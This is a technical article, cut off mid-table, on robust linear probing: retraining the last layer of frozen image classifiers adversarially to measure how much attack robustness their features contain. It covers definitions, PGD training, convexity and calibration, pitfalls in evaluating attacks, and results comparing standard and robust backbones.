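# Robust linear probing: how much adversarial robustness a retrained last layer can extract from frozen features

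## What is a robust feature, and what does a linear head on frozen features measure?

Robust linear probing measures how much resistance to adversarial attack is already available in the internal features of a trained image classifier. A researcher freezes every layer of the network except the last, trains a new last layer, and tests how often the resulting network classifies correctly when an attacker may slightly alter each test image. The method combines two older lines of work, the study of adversarial examples and the use of simple linear classifiers to find out what the layers of a network compute.

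An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed so little that a person would hardly notice, but that the network misclassifies. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations for each image x. This set usually contains every change δ whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is its largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs each image within the budget, and it is hard to interpret without the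 norm and ε.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss. Using this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

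### The backbone and the head

Image classifiers usually end in a linear layer, so the network has the form f(x) = Wφ(x). The backbone φ is every layer except the last, and it maps an image x to a vector φ(x) of penultimate features. The linear head W is a matrix that maps this vector to one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

Training a new linear classifier on a layer's output is an established diagnostic. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as the linear classifier probe and reported that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. *How to Probe* (2025) argues that a probe's behaviour must mostly reflect the frozen backbone, because the probe only forms weighted combinations of the backbone's features. The same paper found, however, that two probes trained on the same features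 with different loss functions gave explanations of different quality. The training of the head therefore also affects the results, and its effect on adversarial robustness can be very large.

### Useful features and robustly useful features

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function f from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

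E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

In words: on average the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and ρ is a floor on how strongly it follows the label. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful if

E[ inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A feature is robust if it still follows the label on average after an attacker, who sees each image, makes the change that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong class. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the usefulness condition but fails the robustness condition even at γ = 0, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. For more than two classes, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) has the feature output one number per class and uses the number for the true class; the definitions are otherwise the same.

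Under these definitions, whether a feature is robust depends on the budget ε, so a feature that is robust at a small ε may fail at a larger one. A feature here is a function, not a visible pattern such as an ear or a stripe. Ilyas and colleagues treat a deep network's penultimate activations as its features, because the final linear classifier takes them as input. Each coordinate of φ(x) is then a feature that one can score.

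The definitions don't specify why a coordinate is brittle. An attack may add a faint pattern typical of another class, or it may exploit an accident of one network's weights. Crawford and colleagues separate these cases by testing whether an attack on one network also changes the outputs of other networks trained identically from different random starts. When they applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in training to attack images built to fool only the target network, that network assigned 85.7% of them to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary attack images. The 2019 definition counts a coordinate as non-robust if either kind of attack can reverse it, so a poor score does not by itself show that the data is the cause.

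### Why a head tests more than a score per feature

Computing the robust usefulness of each coordinate of φ(x) separately would miss how well the coordinates predict the label together. A toy problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p = 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. There are also d = 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η = 0.04. Each weak feature has a usefulness of only 0.04, while the strong one has 0.9. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01 around its mean of 0.04y, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

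An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.08 can shift every weak feature by twice its mean. Their average then centres on −0.04y, so it predicts the wrong label about as often as it predicted the right one before. The attacker can only reduce the strong feature's magnitude from 1 to 0.92, which leaves its sign unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under conditions these numbers meet, a linear classifier trained on clean data gets over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained on the adversarial loss gets p, here 95%, on both. The two classifiers use the same features and differ only in their weights. If the penultimate features of a standard network were like this, retraining the last layer would be a defence that needs little compute.

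Combination can also hide robust information. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works this out for linear features f(x) = aᵀx/‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx. Their robust usefulness is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

where ‖a‖\* is the most that a perturbation of size one can change aᵀx. The attacker thus subtracts a penalty proportional to the budget. Goh shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its useful content is robust. Suppose, then, that one coordinate of φ(x) is r + n and another is n, where r is robust and n is brittle and carries no information about the label. Scored singly, neither coordinate need look robust. A head with weights +1 and −1 recovers r exactly.

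A linear head trained on attacked images is also preferable to per-feature scores because it accounts for the attacker having to choose one perturbation δ per image. A per-feature score allows a different δ for each feature, but the δ that most damages one feature may do little to another, so adding up the separate worst cases can overstate the harm. Training the head searches over all linear combinations of the features and evaluates each combination under a single perturbation per image.

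### Goh's test for robust feature leakage

An early use of a linear head on robust features came out of a dispute about the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify. They took training images, perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to a target class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images when the targets were random, and 43.7% when each class had one fixed target class.

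Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had also shifted robust features towards the target. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agree that this can happen with random targets and give an example. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by only 0.1, which is too little to flip it. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, and then even a shift of 0.1 towards the target creates a small correlation that a model can learn.

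To measure the leak, Goh took the ten linear features of a robust linear CIFAR-10 model, whose robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 he could certify by calculation, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. Trained on the random-target data, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set, where guessing gives 10%. On the fixed-target data it reached 6.81%, so Goh found no leakage there. The CIFAR-10 total in the table of Ilyas and colleagues is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the total than Goh suggests. He compared the 23.5% with 88%, which is close to the table's figure for a restricted version of ImageNet. He also calls his figure a weak lower bound, since the features of a deep robust network might pick up more.

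The fixed-target data also count against Goh's mixing example. If the useful part of every "non-robust" feature were really robust, the attack would flip only the useless part. The network would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class and would fail on the test set, but it did not fail.

Goh's 23.5% is a clean accuracy, obtained from features that are linear functions of the pixels. It shows which signals a dataset contains, whereas the experiments on frozen deep backbones measure accuracy under attack.

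### Two backbones and two ways to train the head

These experiments fit a two-by-two design. The backbone is either standard, meaning trained on unmodified images only, or robust, meaning adversarially trained. Its new head learns either from clean images or from attacked ones. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, trained heads on clean images over both kinds of backbone. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, trained heads on attacked images over both kinds, and on the robust backbone they compared this with clean training. They write the adversarial objective with the frozen and the trainable weights kept apart. For a linear head it becomes

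min over W of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(Wφ(x + δ), y) ]

with φ fixed. The attack runs through the whole network, frozen layers included, while training changes only W.

| | Head trained on clean images | Head trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backbone | The baseline. A low score means only that clean training did not pick a robust combination. | The critical test: does any linear combination of standard features hold up under attack? |
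| Robust backbone | How much robustness comes with the features when the head has never met an attack. | The positive control, and an estimate of the most that a linear head can get from robust features. |

On the robust backbone, the gap between the two columns measures how much robustness adversarial training of the head adds to what the features already provide. On the standard backbone, the gap would be very large if real networks resembled the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

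A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, which makes a head look more robust than it is. Poor training can make the features look less useful for robustness than they are, because the trained head may be worse than the best one available. Poor training is less of a risk here than in full adversarial training. With a frozen backbone and the usual cross-entropy loss, the outer problem of choosing W is convex, because the loss is convex in W for each perturbation and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The inner problem of finding the worst perturbation is still as hard as in full adversarial training.

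### Three claims about robust information

Saying that a standard network "has" robust features can mean that robust information is in the image, that it is in the features φ(x), or that a linear head can extract it from those features. A robust linear head trained on a standard backbone would establish all three, because the head takes φ(x) as input and the backbone computes φ(x) from the image. If training fails to produce a robust head, the information could still be in the features or the image.

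The best supported of these claims is that the image contains robust information. Any adversarially trained network with substantial robust accuracy shows this, because it computes its predictions from the pixels and many of them stay correct under attack. Ilyas and colleagues tried to isolate the robust information. They built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 by altering images until their features in a robust network matched those of other training images, then trained a new network on it with standard training. The new network had 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 21.85% at 0.5, compared with 4.49% and 0.0% for a network trained the same way on the original images.

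Later work has weakened this result. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained self-supervised backbones, which learn without labels, on such data and evaluated them with linear heads. The backbones were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks. In 2026 Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the low accuracy to non-robust features that remain in the "robust" images. This is a serious objection to the idea that one can filter a dataset and then train normally to get a robust model, but the 61.6% still confirms that a robust function of the pixels exists.

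An image can contain information about its class that φ(x) lacks, because the backbone can discard it. If an attacker can perturb a cat image and a dog image, each within the budget, so that both give the same feature vector, no head can classify both correctly. Without such collisions, some function of φ(x) might still recover the class under attack, but that function need not be linear.

A robust linear head needs more than robust information in the features. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) describes the requirement geometrically: a flat boundary in feature space must keep an image and its attacked versions on one side and images of other classes on the other. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) constructs a data distribution that contains robust information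 but has no such boundary. One coordinate gives an accurate linear classifier, but an attack defeats it. The robust signal is a non-linear function of a string of bits, so a non-linear classifier is robust but no linear one is. If φ(x) had this structure, adversarially training a linear head would fail even though the features contain robust information. Failure on a standard backbone is therefore evidence against a robust linear readout of the penultimate features, but not against a non-linear readout of the same features or a readout from earlier layers.

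## How is a robust linear head trained and tested?

When a linear head on frozen features fails under attack, the features are to blame only if training came close to the best available head and the test measured that head correctly. Both conditions depend on details of the procedure, which has several names. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls it adversarial linear fine-tuning, and Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, call it robust linear evaluation. Adversarial linear probing, as a third name has it, runs as follows:

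1. Load a trained network, replace its last layer with a new matrix W, and freeze the backbone φ, including any statistics it stores.
2. For each training image x, search within the budget for a perturbation δ that raises the loss L(Wφ(x + δ), y). The gradient for this search runs back through W and then through all of φ to the pixels.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and take a gradient step on W alone.
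4. Return to step 2, because the perturbations from the last round targeted a head that no longer exists. Stop when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer improves.

The usual search in step 2 is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇δ L(Wφ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε )

Here α is the step size, and clip cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. Hua and colleagues train with seven steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255, and test with ten steps. This takes much more compute than clean probing, because every attack step needs a new pass through the whole backbone, while clean probing can compute φ(x) once per image and store it.

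### The convexity argument

Training minimises the average over images of the worst-case loss

F(W) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(Wφ(x + δ), y)

F is convex in W, as noted earlier, because it is a maximum of convex functions. To check this, take a mixture W = tW₁ + (1 − t)W₂ of two heads, with t between 0 and 1, and let δ\* be the worst perturbation of x for the mixture. Then

F(W) = L(Wφ(x + δ\*), y) ≤ t · L(W₁φ(x + δ\*), y) + (1 − t) · L(W₂φ(x + δ\*), y) ≤ t · F(W₁) + (1 − t) · F(W₂)

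The last step holds because δ\* need not be the worst perturbation for W₁ or for W₂. Averaging over images preserves convexity. The argument works for any non-linear backbone, since φ does not depend on W. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves the corresponding result for linear regression, where the attacker's effect reduces to a norm of the weights.

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. So if the inner maximum is exact, a probe cannot fail because training got stuck in a poor local minimum, which is always possible when training a whole network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so in practice convexity is a good reason to trust the training but not a guarantee.

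Convexity also doesn't determine how quickly training reaches the minimum. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) point out that standard deep learning solvers converge slowly on linear models and so give inaccurate solutions. The guaranteed error of such a solver shrinks in proportion to 1/√k after k steps, compared with 1/k for their projected gradient method and 1/k² for an accelerated version. Cutting the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many steps with a standard solver, 10 times as many with projected gradient, and roughly 3 times as many with the accelerated version. However, their methods need a formula for the worst case, and none exists for an attack through a deep backbone.

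The learning rate matters for the same reason. Hua and colleagues tried base rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the linear head on a robust backbone. On three of their five datasets the best rate was at one end of that range, so a wider search might have found somewhat better heads.

### Low loss is not the same as high robust accuracy

A more basic problem is that training minimises a loss, while the aim is to maximise the share of images that the head classifies correctly under attack. For example, with two classes, a head w might classify 60% of images correctly under attack with a margin of 1 and the other 40% incorrectly with a margin of −3, where the margin is the label (+1 or −1) times the head's score. This head does better than guessing. But scaling up from the zero head towards w immediately raises the average logistic loss, because each misclassified image adds about three times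 as much loss as each correctly classified image removes. The zero head therefore has the lowest loss along this direction, even though it gives every image the same score and cannot distinguish the classes.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. A loss is calibrated if, roughly, minimising it at a given input also minimises the error under attack at that input. Where the two labels are almost equally likely, minimising a convex loss favours scores near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation changes the prediction. In their illustration, the best linear classifier under a convex hinge loss left 10.4% of the points close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex ramp loss.

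The losses in that theorem are functions of the margin on the unattacked input. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) notes that practical algorithms minimise the worst-case value of a convex loss under attack, and adversarial probing does the same. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that these worst-case losses are generally not calibrated either.

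It is hard to say how much this matters for image classifiers. Bao and colleagues also prove that convex losses can be calibrated when no input has nearly even odds of either label, and most photographs in the standard datasets have a clear label. But a probe's input is φ(x), and a poor backbone may map images of different classes to nearly the same features. The condition is therefore least likely to hold for poor backbones, where a probe is also most likely to fail.

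### Attacking the features instead of the image

Some methods perturb the feature vector directly instead of the image. Qi and Shah note that in pretraining this is often done to improve accuracy on later tasks and has little to do with resisting attacks. It has a practical advantage for a linear head because the worst case has an exact formula.

Let the attacker add any vector u with ‖u‖ ≤ r to φ(x). With two classes and a weight vector w, the margin after the attack is y w·(φ(x) + u). Only the term y w·u depends on the attacker. Its smallest value is −r‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm from Goh's penalty, the most that a vector of size one can change the score. The worst-case margin is therefore

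y w·φ(x) − r‖w‖\*

If the ball limits the Euclidean length of u, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, and the worst u points opposite to yw. If the ball limits the largest change to any single coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. With more than two classes, w in the same expression becomes the true class's weights minus another class's weights, and the head is safe at x if the result is positive for every other class. Ribeiro and colleagues get their faster rates by using this formula to turn the min-max problem into an ordinary smooth one.

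An image attacker cannot choose u freely. The attacker chooses δ, and the backbone turns it into the feature displacement φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The set of displacements that allowed δ can produce differs from image to image and may be long in some directions and very thin in others. A ball too small to contain all of these displacements misses some real attacks. A ball large enough to contain them gives a valid guarantee, which bounds on transferred robustness build on, but it also includes displacements that no allowed δ can produce.

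The ball also depends on the arbitrary scale of each feature. Multiplying one feature by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the penalty r‖w‖\*.

#### One strong brittle feature and one weak robust feature

Suppose feature A has a signal of 3, meaning that y times the feature is 3 on a clean image, and the attacker can shift it by up to 5. Feature B has a signal of 1, but the attacker can shift it by up to 0.4. The attacker can shift both features by these amounts at once.

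With equal weights of 1, the total signal is 4 and the worst shift is 5.4, so the margin is −1.4 and the head fails. With a weight of 1 on B alone, the margin is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the head still classifies correctly. For non-negative weights a and b, the worst-case margin is −2a + 0.6b, so any positive weight on A lowers the margin. A negative weight on A lowers it even more, because A's signal then counts against the label as well. Clean training does not take the worst-case shifts into account. Gradient descent from zero weights the features in proportion to their signals, 3 to 1, and weights of 3 and 1 give a worst-case margin of −5.4.

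We now replace the image attack with a feature ball that limits each coordinate's change to r. With r = 5, enough to cover A, the formula gives every possible head a negative margin, wrongly suggesting that the features contain nothing robust. With r = 0.4, which is right for B, the best head for a fixed total weight of 1 puts all of it on A. The formula gives this head a margin of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, but its real margin is 3 − 5 = −2, so neither value of r leads to the head that works.

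#### Two brittle features with a robust sum

In the second example, φ₁ = y + n and φ₂ = y − n, where the attacker picks any n between −3 and 3. Each feature fails alone because the attacker can reduce its margin to 1 − 3 = −2. Their sum is 2y, which the attacker cannot change because n cancels.

The weights do not have to be exactly equal. For non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, the worst-case margin is w₁ + w₂ − 3|w₁ − w₂|, which is positive whenever the ratio of the weights is between 1/2 and 2. Adversarial training of the head would easily find such weights. Clean training might not, because if n is zero on unmodified images, weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same clean loss.

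A feature ball must have r = 3 to cover these displacements, which gives the sum a margin of 2 − 3 · 2 = −4, but the real margin is 2. The ball lets the attacker lower both features together, whereas a real displacement that lowers one always raises the other by the same amount. One hopes to find this kind of structure in a standard backbone, and an attack on the features alone would hide it.

### Two errors with opposite signs

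R(W) is the true robust accuracy of a head W, and R\* is the highest value that any linear head on the same features can reach. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly, so one has to approximate it with a finite attack. The measured robust accuracy is therefore at least R(W), as long as the attack stays within the budget.

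Imperfect training has the opposite effect, because no trained head can be more robust than the best head (R(W) ≤ R\*). A measured score can therefore be above or below R\*. A high score under a weak attack is weak evidence that the head is robust. A low score shows that this particular head is not robust, since a stronger attack could only lower the score further, but it doesn't show how robust another head could be with the same features.

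On CIFAR-10, R\* is at least 10%. A head that always outputs the same class has 10% robust accuracy at any budget, because changing the image doesn't change its output. A probe with robust accuracy below 10% is therefore not the most robust linear head available, although the constant head extracts no information from the features.

Li and colleagues define the robustness of a representation as R\*, the maximum over linear heads, but in their experiments they train the heads on clean images, which gives R(W) for one head. The two quantities can differ by several points even on backbones trained for robustness. In results that Qi and Shah collected for RoCL, a self-supervised backbone trained on adversarial examples, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.27% with a clean-trained head and 47.69% with an adversarially trained head. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness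 from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) found only a small gain from adversarial training of the head on AdvCL, another such backbone.

### Attacks that are too weak

The most common weakness in testing is an attack with too few steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises an evaluation that used ten steps of size ε/10, which is unlikely to converge. Starting from the clean image, such an attack reaches the edge of the perturbation budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. The easiest check is to double the number of steps and see whether robust accuracy falls.

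Running PGD for more steps may still overestimate robustness. Li and colleagues measured 14.35% robust accuracy on one classifier with 1,000 steps of PGD, but 12.37% with AutoAttack, which combines gradient attacks with a random search that needs no gradients. Hua and colleagues' linear heads also score lower on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD.

A much larger error arises when a network masks its gradients, so that they do not point towards adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make gradient attacks fail without reducing the number of harmful perturbations. One example is the defence *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which attaches linear classifiers to several layers of a network and trains them jointly with it. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the classifiers' scores with a ranking rule. It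 appeared to give high robustness without adversarial training.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested this defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack left 61.8% robust accuracy, and PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then built perturbations on a copy of the model that averaged the scores instead of ranking them. Applying these perturbations to the original model lowered its accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and using more steps with a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. AutoAttack, which many papers treat as the definitive test, therefore overstated robust accuracy by about 50 points here.

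Severe gradient masking is less likely in a plain network with a linear head, which has neither random noise nor a ranking rule, but it is still possible. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models whose only unusual part was a small convolutional network in front of the classifier. A linear head can also mask gradients through scale alone. Multiplying W by a very large number leaves the predictions unchanged but saturates the softmax, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can then round to zero.

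*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five checks for masking, which Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018, to a defended network:

- Many steps should do more damage than one. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step of PGD and 44.83% after 40.
- Attacking the network directly should work better than borrowing perturbations from another network, which left 70.13%.
- An attack with no effective limit on the perturbation should always succeed, and accuracy did fall to 0%.
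- Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. It found none in 100,000 tries per image.
- A larger budget should lower accuracy. It fell from 44.83% at 8/255 to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% with each doubling.

Passing all five is reassuring but doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Zhang and colleagues use a more direct test, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed every time, but the attack in the original evaluation of the defence succeeded only 60% of the time. Since a probing experiment already trains new heads on a frozen backbone, this test would add little work.

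### Attacks on the wrong thing

An evaluation can also aim a strong attack at something other than the full classifier. One way is to perturb stored features, which has the consequences worked out above. Another is to save images attacked against the network's original head and test every new head on them. This saves computation, but it tests whether perturbations transfer from one head to another, and the second check (70.13% against 44.83%) shows how much weaker transferred perturbations can be. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole system, which here means both φ and the final W.

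The choice of attack budget needs the same care. Hua and colleagues trained heads at 8/255 on a backbone trained at ε = 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, adversarial linear probing kept 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 67.3% when the network's bias terms were also tuned. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 30.9% for the linear head and 35.9% for bias tuning. They conjecture that the backbone was never robust at the larger budget, which a linear head cannot repair. Testing at only one budget would have hidden either linear probing's advantage at 4/255 or how fast it deteriorates. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports a similar loss of effectiveness at higher attack strengths in adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models, and suggests that the cause is overfitting to the training budget of 1/255.

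Sometimes an attack exceeds its budget by mistake, and the measured robust accuracy is then too low. The first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues had this error. Their code ran several attacks in a row and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow with every stage. In the corrected version, they save the final images to disk and test the defence on them with a separate script.

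Preprocessing causes a less obvious version of the same problem. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and many pretrained backbones expect 224. If the attack starts after resizing, the attacker controls 49 times as many pixels as the original image has, which makes the test too harsh. Starting the attack after normalisation makes the test far too easy. A typical pipeline divides each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so a budget of 8/255 applied after that division permits a change of only about 1.8/255 in the original image. Hua and colleagues avoid both errors by making resizing and normalisation part of the attacked model, reasoning that a real attacker has no access to the preprocessed image.

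Last, batch normalisation can change a backbone that is meant to be frozen. This layer, common in convolutional networks, rescales each channel by a mean and a variance. In training mode it takes these from the current batch and also updates stored averages for later use, even if the optimiser never changes the layer's weights. While the head trains, the stored averages shift towards those of the attacked images from the new dataset. This changes φ, so the final score is for a partly adapted backbone. These statistics can matter enough that TWINS, a 2023 fine-tuning method that Hua and colleagues use as a baseline, keeps separate sets for the pretraining data and the new data. A probe can avoid the problem by keeping the backbone in evaluation mode throughout, during both the attacks and the updates of W, and checking afterwards that the stored averages have not changed. Vision transformers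 mostly avoid it because they normalise each image by itself and store no averages.

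## How much robust accuracy does a linear head get from standard and from adversarially trained backbones?

Hua and colleagues (CVPR 2024) provide the most direct measurements. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarially trained heads had less than 2% robust accuracy on standard backbones and between 36% and 54% on robust backbones.

The backbones used two architectures of similar size. ViT-B is a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Swin-B relates patches only within local windows, which shift from layer to layer. The standard backbones were trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The robust backbones were trained to classify ImageNet images attacked with three steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. A third kind of ViT backbone came from CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions,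 here from about two billion pairs.

Hua and colleagues then trained new heads for CIFAR-10 and for Caltech256, a set of everyday objects in 257 classes. Training used seven PGD steps and testing used ten, both at 8/255. The linear heads scored as follows, in per cent:

| Backbone | Pretraining | CIFAR-10, clean / PGD | Caltech256, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Standard ImageNet | 52.99 / 0.21 | 53.80 / 0.50 |
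| ViT-B | CLIP | 74.88 / 0.00 | 26.06 / 0.54 |
| ViT-B | Robust ImageNet | 84.42 / 35.81 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| Swin-B | Standard ImageNet | 42.13 / 1.62 | 25.92 / 0.60 |
| Swin-B | Robust ImageNet | 84.16 / 37.30 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, but that hardly matters for the standard and CLIP rows, since a stronger attack could only lower their scores. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the low scores on CIFAR-10, because a ten-class head on ViT-B's 768 features has fewer than 8,000 weights to fit to about 50,000 images.

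More surprisingly, the robust backbones also give higher accuracy than the standard ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, by 31 points with ViT and 42 with Swin, even though adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy. This is probably because the heads learned only from attacked images. If an attack moves a standard backbone's features a long way, the head trains on feature vectors that clean images rarely produce.

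The comparison is weakened by its use of ready-made backbones from several sources, whose training recipes may differ in more than the use of attacks. But those other differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between 0.21% and 35.81%.

### Less robust than a constant answer

On CIFAR-10, a head that gives every image the same label gets 10% robust accuracy. All three heads on non-robust backbones do worse than this, so 0.21% is a poor estimate of R\*, the best robust accuracy any linear head could reach.

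The comparison with a constant answer is less obvious on Caltech256 because the test classes differ in size. Hua and colleagues took the same number of training and validation images from each of the 257 classes and tested on the rest, so the large classes dominate the test set. Always answering with a large class would therefore score more than the 0.39% expected with equal classes, which is slightly less than the three heads scored. When Hua and colleagues adapted the CLIP backbone with LoRA, the network scored 4.86% both with and without an attack, as it would if it gave every image the same common label. If it did, a constant answer has eight to ten times the robust accuracy of the heads on non-robust backbones.

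Training can produce such heads because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. With ten equal scores, that probability is 1/10 and the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.303. Now suppose that, after the attack, one wrong class leads the true class by a margin m and the other eight classes tie with the true one. The loss on that image is

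ln(9 + eᵐ)

The loss is 5.06 for m = 5 and 2.304 for m = 0.01. If every attacked image is misclassified this way, robust accuracy is 0% in both cases, even though the second head has less than half the loss of the first. A constant head that prefers "frog" by the same 0.01 has an average loss of 2.303, only 0.001 lower than the second head's, but its robust accuracy is 10%.

When an attacker can reverse any feature the head relies on, the easiest way to lower the adversarial loss is to shrink the weights. Shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the head can keep 53% clean accuracy as its margins approach zero, while still misclassifying every attacked image.

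A head can have a lower loss than the constant answer and still misclassify every attacked image. Suppose that attacks make the classifier mistake cats for dogs but not for trucks. For an attacked cat, let the score be 1 for cat, 2 for dog and −0.375 for each of the other eight classes. The loss is 1.75, well below the constant answer's 2.303, because the true class still has the second-highest score. If all images behave this way, robust accuracy is zero, and even a perfect optimiser would select this head over the constant one.

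#### Which robust heads would training have found?

The same loss also indicates what the failed heads rule out. Close to the point where all scores are equal, the loss on an image changes by the average score minus the score of the true class. Take a candidate head that classifies a share p of attacked images correctly, with the true class ahead of the other nine by m. On the remaining images, one wrong class leads the other nine by k times m. A small step from equal scores towards this head lowers the loss by 0.9m on each correct image and raises it by 0.1km on each incorrect one. The average loss falls only if

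p > k / (9 + k)

A head passes this test if its robust accuracy exceeds 10% for k = 1, 25% for k = 3, or 50% for k = 9. Because the adversarial loss is convex in W, a head that fails the test never has a lower loss than equal scores, however large its weights become.

So if a standard backbone supported a head with 60% robust accuracy and moderate errors, adversarial training should have moved towards it. The near-zero scores are strong evidence that no such head exists. They are only weak evidence against a head with 15% robust accuracy and large errors, because training could fail to find one.

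If the heads of Hua and colleagues had tiny margins, their adversarial loss should be close to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and ln 257 ≈ 5.55 on Caltech256, but Hua and colleagues report only accuracies for these heads. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, where they adversarially trained all the weights of standard backbones, not just the head. With a Swin backbone on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, the adversarial loss hardly fell during the first 20 epochs (passes through the training images), and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it. Equal losses mean that the attack barely changes the scores, as expected if the network gives nearly the same scores to every image. The comparison is loose, because their networks also had very low clean accuracy at that stage, while the linear heads on CIFAR-10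 reached 42% or more.

### What the backbone supplies and what the head adds

On the robust backbones, Hua and colleagues also trained heads on clean images, which separates the robustness that comes with the features from the gain that adversarial training of the head brings:

| Backbone and dataset | Clean-trained head, clean / PGD | Adversarially trained head, clean / PGD | Gain under PGD | Gain as share of final robust accuracy |
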